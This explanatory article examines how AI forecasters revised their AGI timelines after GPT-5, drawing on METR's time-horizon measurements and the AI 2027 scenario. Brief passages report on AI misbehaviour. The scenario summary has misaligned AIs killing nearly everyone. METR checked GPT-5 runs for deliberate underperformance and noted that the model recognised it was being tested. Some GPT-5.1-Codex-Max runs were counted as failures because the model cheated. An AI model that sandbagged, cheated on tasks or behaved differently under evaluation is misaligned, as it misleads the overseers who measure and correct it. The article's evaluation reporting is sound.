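# The AI Futures Project's timelines reassessment after GPT-5 (August 2025)

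## What AI 2027 forecast, and the measure used to check it

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that forecasts when AI will match and then surpass human experts. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved from 2028 to about the end of 2029. By AGI the group means an AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Kokotajlo had said in the spring that before revising his dates, he would watch one measurement over the summer, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete.

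Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He says he left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He was already known as a forecaster for a 2021 blog post that anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. Eli Lifland, who leads much of the group's timelines modelling, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

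*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Lifland summarised the plot on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, mostly at coding, and by early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading company's model. AIs then build better AIs, and this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, gets its AIs to share human goals.

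### The most likely year and the median date

The authors did not think AGI was 50% likely by 2027. They meant 2027 as the modal year, the single year in which a forecaster thinks an event most likely. The median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, can fall well after it, since AGI could arrive only a little sooner than expected but could arrive very much later. Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs (the figures are invented):

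| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% |
| Later or never | 27%, spread over many decades | |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. But she puts the odds at nearly two to one that it won't arrive by the end of that year, and her median is late 2028.

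In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and moving it would have been annoying. Most of the authors had modes around 2027 or 2028, but their medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many readers still took the title as a firm date, so the authors added a correction to the scenario's page in November 2025.

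Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, mainly because of the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. They argued that a model that tops a benchmark of AI research tasks would still lack much of what a working engineer can do, such as handling a large codebase or working without an automatic score to check against, and that closing each gap would take further months. Kokotajlo added that the "pretraining slowdown", meaning disappointing gains from larger initial training runs, had probably shaped his intuitions and made him receptive to this argument.

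Lifland was more cautious. In April 2025 his median forecast for AGI was 2031, a year earlier than it had been in December. The group's models gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineers much faster and more cheaply. His personal median for that milestone was 2030, because the models might be flawed or incomplete and other methods gave later dates. He then added a year to get to AGI.

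### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its time-horizon graph in March 2025. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment that the team had by then formed its views and mostly finished writing the scenario. The graph was therefore a later check on the scenario, although Lifland and Jurkovic used it in the forecast they published alongside.

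Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to make it 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers relied on estimates.

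They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to the decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ amount of time, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 0.8. With natural logarithms, it equals $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is always shorter than $h$ and is four to six times shorter in METR's data.

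A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are closer to new hires than to experienced employees. When METR tried out issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks, though Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving at a similar rate on those.

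The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes METR's original figures of 212 and 213 days. All four figures are close to 210 days, or seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

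It was harder to tell whether the pace had already increased. Models from 2024 alone implied a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, but the 2024–2025 data included only seven frontier models. Later data supported the faster pace, and 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* now puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because a horizon can rise quickly through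 that range without much gain in ability, any acceleration there should be interpreted with care.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two can be hard to tell apart over a couple of years, but they eventually reach very different levels.

If the first doubling takes $T$ days and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the one before, with $r$ below 1, the total time for all the doublings is

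$$T + Tr + Tr^2 + \dots = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

The sum of these infinitely many doubling times is finite. With $T$ at 210 days and $r$ at 0.9, the horizon would pass every length, even a millennium, within 2,100 days, or just under six years. At a constant 210 days per doubling, it would double ten times in that period, growing roughly a thousandfold.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* sets out two common arguments that they are. The first is that a superintelligence could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. The second, in Lifland's version, is that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new skills, whereas an AI that can manage a hundred-year project already has nearly all the skills it needs for a five-hundred-year one, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes.

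The first argument is weaker than it looks under METR's definition. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) concede in *Timelines Forecast* that METR measures absolute success, not success relative to people, so even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon as long as it fails more often on longer tasks. They reply that the horizon could still become enormous. The data available in March 2025 did not favour superexponential growth either. METR found that an exponential fitted them much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. METR (2026) still accepts that growth will probably become superexponential eventually, but objects that the AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on exactly how superexponential it is, and there is little data on that. Lifland has said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is not very sensitive to past data. That seems to me a correct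 reading of the argument, but it also means that a few new models can show little more than whether the acceleration has begun.

### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's trend from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate of that horizon was ten years of working time on METR's kind of task, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He chose such a long horizon partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. Jurkovic estimated six weeks.

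AI 2027's timelines forecast used 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between the seven-month trend and the faster recent one. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down.

Ten working years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times Claude's 15 minutes, which is a little over 16 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they take about 73 months in total and end in spring 2031. If the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, they take about 37 months and end in spring 2028. Both calculations use the same starting point and threshold, so the three-year difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the growth.

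The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems in-house than they have released. It also includes AI speeding up AI research along the way. Lifland's settings gave a median of August 2027 over many runs, each using values drawn from all these ranges. That is earlier than either date worked out by hand, apparently mostly because of the assumed research speed-up.

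The second method was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument turned into numbers. It estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds up the months needed to close each remaining gap. Lifland gave this method more weight. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied three outside forecasters, whose combined estimates were later than those of either author. The medians for a superhuman coder were:

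| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, Lifland revised both models, chiefly to take better account of diminishing returns to research. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The group later found a bug that had exaggerated the research speed-up, an error of about nine months. The time-horizon median shifted by 18 months within weeks of publication, with hardly any new evidence about AI, which is a good reason to treat the model's dates as rough.

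### What Kokotajlo said he would wait for

Kokotajlo had endorsed the superexponential view as soon as METR's graph appeared. In a comment on the graph, he called it probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines. He expected each doubling to take about 10% less time than the last, and said that a quick calculation with Lifland on that basis gave AGI in 2028.

In April METR added measurements of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the new points were already above the exponential trend. That spring he also agreed with a sceptic that his timelines would lengthen significantly if coding horizons failed to keep up with METR's trend. When a reader then asked whether the new measurements had changed his 2028 median, he said he would wait to see what happened over the summer before updating again. If the horizon trend was already accelerating, he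 wrote, "it'll be clear by the summer & my timelines will shorten accordingly."

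## What GPT-5 scored against the projections

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, during the summer Kokotajlo had said he would wait for. METR had tested the model's reasoning version for three weeks before the release. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5*, gives METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon as about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR's own pages give 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, with an interval from about 8 to 65 minutes.

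Both figures were records. At the time, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. (METR's estimates for a model vary between publications, which is why its paper gives 110 minutes for o3.) The previous best 80% horizon was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore doesn't mean that it had even odds on each task of that length.

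METR thought the score fit the long-run trend. It also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, and expected this to remain true even after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers the same summer, says that AI capabilities may recently have grown faster than the long-run trend.

### Why the figure might be too low

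Commenters on the forum LessWrong gave two reasons why METR's evaluation might have understated GPT-5's time horizon. The first was spurious failures, where the model fails because the task is faulty, for instance because its instructions are ambiguous. Without these failures, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 41 minutes. The second was the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process in one attempt. METR thought GPT-5 might have done better with a larger budget.

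METR returned to both points in November 2025, when it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to nearly three hours. METR warned that this procedure biases the estimate upwards, because its staff had looked for faults only in failed runs. It also compared several models at different token budgets and concluded that more tokens were unlikely to improve their results.

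METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that those failures reflected a lack of ability. METR also used another AI model to check 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 had scored low on purpose, and found no clear evidence that it had. However, GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly named the METR task it was working on.

METR's horizon estimates also depend on its rule that a run counts as a failure if the model clearly got its result by cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR re-marked 14 of 385 runs as failures, which lowered the estimated horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Re-marking a few runs can therefore change an estimate by more than the difference between GPT-5's horizon and o3's.

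### The later revision

The largest change came in January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, to just over three and a half hours.

| 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
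|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut would still leave GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 51 minutes, well above its original score.

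METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its estimates, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models should be less affected, but the revision of the tasks also changed GPT-5's lead over o3. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's on the original tasks, the only ratio forecasters had in August 2025, and almost 1.8 times on the new ones. Because GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, the first ratio implies a doubling about every 200 days, close to the long-run trend, and the second implies one about every 137 days, much nearer to the faster trend since 2024.

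### Greenblatt's forecast

Shortly before the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a median prediction of 2.75 hours for GPT-5's 50% horizon. He started from o3's horizon of 1.5 hours and assumed the fast trend, in which horizons double every four months. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3, so this gave three hours. He then subtracted 15 minutes, partly because early reports about GPT-5 and the results for Claude Opus 4 had made him a little more pessimistic, and partly because he suspected that METR's tests might understate longer horizons.

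The measured score was about half an hour below his median, or within a few minutes of it when spurious failures are excluded. On version 1.1's tasks, GPT-5's lead over o3 is also close to the ratio he predicted. His forecast was good, but it allowed for a wide range of outcomes, so the result was not a severe test of his method.

Greenblatt also wrote in advance what different scores would mean. He had been considering whether AI companies could make unusually fast progress by scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on long software tasks. He thought a horizon above six hours, two doublings from o3, would be a sign that they could, and a score below the trend would be fairly strong evidence that they couldn't. But he warned that a shortfall would be hard to recognise, because the difference between a two-hour and a three-hour horizon is "legitimately hard to measure".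 GPT-5's horizon was between two and three hours.

### The curve AI 2027 had published

A graph on AI 2027's website showed METR's data with a superexponential curve that projected an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. A LessWrong user called Tdko compared this with GPT-5's 25 minutes and called the score "strong evidence against the superexponential model". Tdko expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and couldn't imagine a later model in 2025 reaching eight times its horizon.

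The arithmetic supports Tdko. To grow from 25 minutes to four hours in the 146 days of 2025 left after GPT-5's release, the 80% horizon would have had to double 3.3 times, or once every 45 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February to GPT-5, it grew from 15 to 25 minutes, a pace of one doubling in about 220 days. The 50% horizon grew faster, at one doubling in about 126 days, but that is still nearly three times too slow.

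Measurement error doesn't make the curve plausible either. If GPT-5's true 80% horizon had been 65 minutes, the top of METR's interval, reaching four hours by the end of the year would still have required a doubling every 78 days. Another commenter disputed that GPT-5 would be the year's biggest release, guessing from its price and speed that it was a fairly small model. A larger jump could still have come later in the year, but in November METR measured an 80% horizon of only about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

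Lifland agreed that progress seemed slower than in AI 2027, and said his own median had been later than the scenario when it came out. He said the curve was a simplified version of the group's model, apologised for it, and accepted that it was reasonable to judge the group by it. But he maintained that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model. To show this, he plotted METR's data against simulated runs in which growth was superexponential and a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. He used both the original model and a version with the bug in its research speed-up fixed. The fix made the runs match older data much better and GPT-5 slightly worse. He had not made the same graph for the model's May update, but guessed that the fit would look a little worse.

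"Simplified" understated how much the curve differed from the model. In June, the blogger and computational physicist titotal had objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the curve did not come from the model at all. titotal had gone through the forecast's code and had not found the graph in it. The graph's caption said each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The team had also adjusted the curve when it added new data points. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model.

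titotal's main concern was how the team had used the graph. Alexander had presented the curve as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had written that a new data point was consistent with it, though he added that it was far too early to tell. If the curve isn't the model's output, a good fit is no evidence for the model.

Lifland then compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and agreed that it did not represent them. He and Kokotajlo apologised, promised to correct the graph in future communications, and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. They had conceded the error two months before GPT-5, but Tdko was still right to test the curve because it was the group's most visible numerical prediction about time horizons.

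### The coding benchmark

Tdko also pointed to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of open-source software. The model is given the code and a description of the problem and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The scenario's projection for mid-2025 was 85%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5, barely above the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored.

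The size of this miss depends on the starting point. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* starts from 72%, roughly what OpenAI had reported for o3. The scenario expected a gain of 13 percentage points from there, and GPT-5 gained three. Tdko put the record in April at about 64%, which would mean GPT-5 gained 11 points of an expected 21. GPT-5 fell well short from either starting point, and this result doesn't have the wide error bars of a time horizon estimate.

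Many other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, while the actual score was 80.9%. The same participants were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, with a median forecast of 1.1 and an outcome of 1.13. The shortfall on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI was getting better at research engineering, which matters more for AI 2027.

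### What one score could show

A rough calculation shows why Lifland could abandon the curve but keep the model. It extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in late February 2025, at three rates. The third row uses the model's central values for superexponential growth.

| 80% time horizon | 7 August 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
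| Doubling every 4.5 months | 34 minutes | 72 minutes |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |
| AI 2027's published curve | | about 4 hours |
| GPT-5, as measured | 25 minutes (8 to 65) | |

Exponential and superexponential projections that start at the same pace differ by less than a minute in August 2025, so no test of GPT-5 could have told them apart. The score is closest to the seven-month trend, but METR's interval easily covers all three rates. The full model would run somewhat faster than the third row because it also includes AI speeding up AI research, and the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 are faster than the model's average. Those runs fit the score less well, consistent with Lifland's statement that GPT-5 did not *strongly* contradict them. This is a modest defence, because a model that allows so many trajectories will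 usually include some that fit.

titotal had made a similar point about the data as a whole. He fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters, and the fits were almost equally good. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was then still at a few months. One more data point at two hours could hardly settle which is closer to the truth.

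GPT-5 did not reach the six hours or more that Greenblatt had thought possible, and there was no sign in its score that growth was about to become as steep as the published curve. But the result could not show that the fast trend had ended, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. Anyone who, like Kokotajlo, had expected to see a clear acceleration by the summer had reason to move their predicted date somewhat later, but not by many years.

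## How Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their estimates

Kokotajlo announced his new date in a short post on X. He wrote that he had talked to Greenblatt about AGI timelines the day before, and he recommended Greenblatt's new post. He "directionally" agreed with it, though his own median was about the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo's post in its history of his forecasts and dates it to August 2025. Greenblatt's post came out on 20 August, so Kokotajlo's must have appeared between then and the end of the month.

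The group published no calculation with the new date, and posted nothing on its blog between 24 July and 22 September. Lifland told Tdko in August that the group was working on a much improved model, which it released in December. In its history, the group counts a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to the end of 2029 was a delay of about 18 months.

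### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. AI companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning, and larger pretraining runs might start to work well. He thought the best models could then have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

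The companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and by Greenblatt's account several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed. He estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But he noted that o3 could have caused a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the historical average. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

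He then revised his forecast for the full automation of AI research and development:

| When AI can fully automate AI research | Greenblatt at the start of 2025 | Greenblatt in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between then and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

He took ten percentage points from the earliest period and moved half of them to the next four years. So he thought very fast timelines were much less likely than before, but his view of the early 2030s barely changed.

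Greenblatt's 15% starts from about a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person a month. He calculated that this would require the length of tasks AI can do to double every 96 days on average. AI would then have to automate research engineering, the building and running of experiments, which he expected to take substantially more than another year. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to 18 months. He thought both steps were unlikely to be finished in 2028 even if AI could do the month-long tasks by the start of the year, so this route gives less than half of the 25%, or under 12.5%. The rest of his 15% has to come from other routes, such as a breakthrough that speeds up progress beyond the trend.

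Greenblatt also considered an argument for shorter timelines. Progress in 2025 had stayed on or somewhat above the trend in time horizons, which made him more confident that fairly fast growth would last and could have raised his estimate for 2033. But he had also thought unusually fast progress was quite plausible, and he decided that its absence outweighed this argument.

### From 25 minutes to a working month

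Greenblatt estimated that AI was four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The number of doublings between them is

$$n = \log_2\frac{10{,}020}{25} \approx 8.65$$

At 170 days each, 8.65 doublings take 1,470 days. If doublings average half that, the total halves too. If the first takes 170 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

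$$170 \times \frac{1-0.9^{8.65}}{1-0.9} \approx 1{,}017 \text{ days}$$

Counting from GPT-5's release, this gives:

| How the 80% horizon grows | Time to a working month | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 170 days | 4.0 years | August 2029 |
| First doubling in 170 days, each later one 10% shorter | 2.8 years | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 85 days on average | 2.0 years | August 2027 |

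The uncertainty in GPT-5's score affects the dates less than the choice of row does. METR's interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. Starting from 65 minutes brings the first date forward by about eight months, and starting from 8 minutes delays it by about nine.

A bigger weakness is that much of the extrapolation goes beyond what anyone can measure. Greenblatt suspected that METR's tasks might not measure horizons accurately beyond about eight hours. Going from 25 minutes to eight hours takes 4.3 doublings, so about half of the growth in the table lies beyond that point. He also thought that horizons would stop meaning much once AI could do month-long tasks, and he was not very confident extrapolating four years ahead. The companies' computing power would probably be growing more slowly by then, while broader skills might make horizons grow faster.

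### Where Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed

In a footnote, Greenblatt named his two biggest disagreements with Kokotajlo. One was over the chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, on average, before AI could do month-long tasks. Kokotajlo put this chance at about 35%, while Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%.

Doubling twice as fast, every 85 days on average, is a demanding standard. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb from the spring was that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 170 days, that rule gives an average of 118 days. To average 85, each doubling would have to be about 20% shorter than the last. But if the 135-day pace of 2025 was real and not a bump from o3, the 10% rule gives an average of 93 days, which is nearly fast enough. The disagreement about superexponential growth therefore depends partly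 on how fast horizons were already growing in August 2025.

Greenblatt gave three reasons for expecting no great acceleration before horizons reach a month. First, a plain exponential is the simpler curve and has fit the data well so far. Second, he thought that among people, the skills needed for a task of a few months are also enough for one that takes years, but the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for a task of several months. He therefore expected horizons to start growing much faster only once they reach a few months. Third, he expected AI to acquire this kind of generality later than people do.

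A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post added a practical difficulty. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks, and a single attempt at a long enough task could take longer than the horizon is supposed to take to double. AI agents work much faster than people, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. But longer attempts still use more computing power, and Kokotajlo took that seriously.

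Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long it would take to go from AI that can do month-long benchmark tasks to AI that can automate research engineering. Greenblatt's median estimate was around two years, even with AI speeding up the research. Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the gap might be short because many AI agents working in parallel, with good tools and some human help, might greatly speed up AI research before any single model could reliably do a month's work.

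Greenblatt's figures put month-long tasks in August 2029, research engineering two years later, and the rest of AI research three to eighteen months after that, which gives a rough date between late 2031 and early 2033. Adding central guesses doesn't give a true median, but the result is close to his own forecast of 45% by the start of 2033.

Kokotajlo's median was at least three years earlier than Greenblatt's, and it was for AGI, which requires more than automating AI research. At Greenblatt's growth rate, AI would manage month-long tasks only four or five months before Kokotajlo's date. Kokotajlo's 35% probability of much faster growth isn't enough to explain that date, because even if AGI arrived by the end of 2029 in all of those cases, he would need another 15 percentage points to reach 50%, or almost a quarter of the remaining 65%. Those points would have to come from milder acceleration,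 a short gap after month-long tasks, or a breakthrough. He "directionally" agreed with Greenblatt that timelines should lengthen, but he still expected AGI much sooner.

### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 9 September 2025, why his median had moved first to 2028 and then to 2029. He said that, in a sense, the group had improved its timelines model and he was going with the new result.

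Kokotajlo didn't say which version he meant, but it may have been Lifland's May revision, which had moved the medians for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030. After titotal's critique in June, the group said that Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed that revision in depth or worked it into his overall views, but planned to do so soon. If he did so over the summer, that would explain why his date moved in August although no new model had been published. He could also have been relying on early work on the model that came out in December.

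Kokotajlo thought METR's time-horizon study had mattered more than any other evidence from outside the group and had moved his dates back a little. The timing fits poorly with his move from 2028 to 2029. METR published the study in March, so it was not new evidence in August, and his quick calculation from it gave 2028, which was already his median. The study may have affected him more slowly, as he spent the following months thinking in terms of its trend.

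His next reason was a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. It timed experienced programmers working on large, established codebases, with and without AI assistants. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but tended to believe it had sped them up a little.

Some staff at AI companies had told Kokotajlo that AI was already doubling their overall pace of progress. He concluded from the trial that such people were probably overestimating its help. He also reasoned that if assistants that could do roughly one-hour tasks already made research 25% faster, models that could do month-long tasks would presumably speed it up far more. But if those assistants gave almost no speed-up, a large one was probably further away.

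Kokotajlo cautioned that the trial was "hard mode" for AI, because the programmers knew their code very well and most had little experience with AI tools. He said the question was still open and hoped for more such studies. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that a later METR study measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and that METR thought this estimate was probably too low. These later findings weaken the trial as a reason for later dates, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known about them in August 2025.

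Kokotajlo did not list GPT-5 among these reasons. When the interviewer asked whether it had felt like a big update, he answered, "It was a very small update, but it was an update." The model was on METR's trend or slightly above it. Because the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been very large, he had thought before the release that there was some chance a model called GPT-5 would be another big step and the trend would start to bend upwards. When that didn't happen, he took it as slight evidence for longer timelines.

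He also explained why his median was around 2029. He expected that within a few years companies would no longer have the money to keep multiplying their spending on training, which would slow progress. He guessed that models can do tasks about as long as the ones they trained on, and that training on tasks ten times longer takes at least ten times as much computing power. But by then AI might be speeding up AI research, or generalising from shorter tasks to much longer ones. He thought there was about a 50% chance that one of these accelerations would come before the slowdown in spending.

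With the two so close together, small differences in the current pace can have large effects. If progress is slightly slow, investment may taper off before AI can speed up its own development, which would slow progress further. Slightly faster progress has the opposite effect. A little evidence about the trend can therefore move Kokotajlo's median by more than seems warranted. This sensitivity also leaves a wide range of possible dates. He put 80% or 90% of his probability on roughly the next ten years and the rest on much later.

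### Lifland's revisions

Lifland's median moved further than Kokotajlo's over the year, and none of his revisions came in August. The AI Futures Project lists his median dates for AGI as follows:

| 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI | What he based the change on |
|---|---|---|
| April | 2031 | The original timelines model, with later dates from other methods |
| July | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's developer trial |
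| November | 2035 | Early results from the group's new model |

The July revision came before GPT-5. Corrections to the model since May had pushed its dates back by more than a year, which could explain much of the two-year delay in Lifland's median even without the developer trial. But he had never adopted the model's dates as his own, so the corrections may not have moved his median by the same amount.

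GPT-5's score was available by November, but the group attributes Lifland's further move to 2035 to intermediate results from its new forecasting model. Kokotajlo's date moved only to around 2030 that month. The gap between their medians widened from about three years in April to about five in November, even though they worked on the same project and saw the same evidence. This suggests that their assumptions about how to turn the evidence into a date mattered at least as much as the evidence itself.

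### The charge of over-updating

A reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether he was inferring too much from a single model. OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that would match its competitors, a low price that would hurt Anthropic's profits, or a release that wouldn't alarm the public, rather than the most capable model it could release. In any of these cases, GPT-5 would be a poor guide to what OpenAI could build.

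Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He said the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year, and he conceded that a title about 2025 "as of GPT-5" might have been more accurate.

What he wrote before the release supports him. He had remarked that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than the case for fast progress implied, and that OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering. He worried that he had not yet updated enough on this, and planned to reconsider his timelines a few weeks after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5's score was also close to his forecast, so it could not have surprised him much. The reader's explanations for GPT-5 don't account for the earlier models from other companies.

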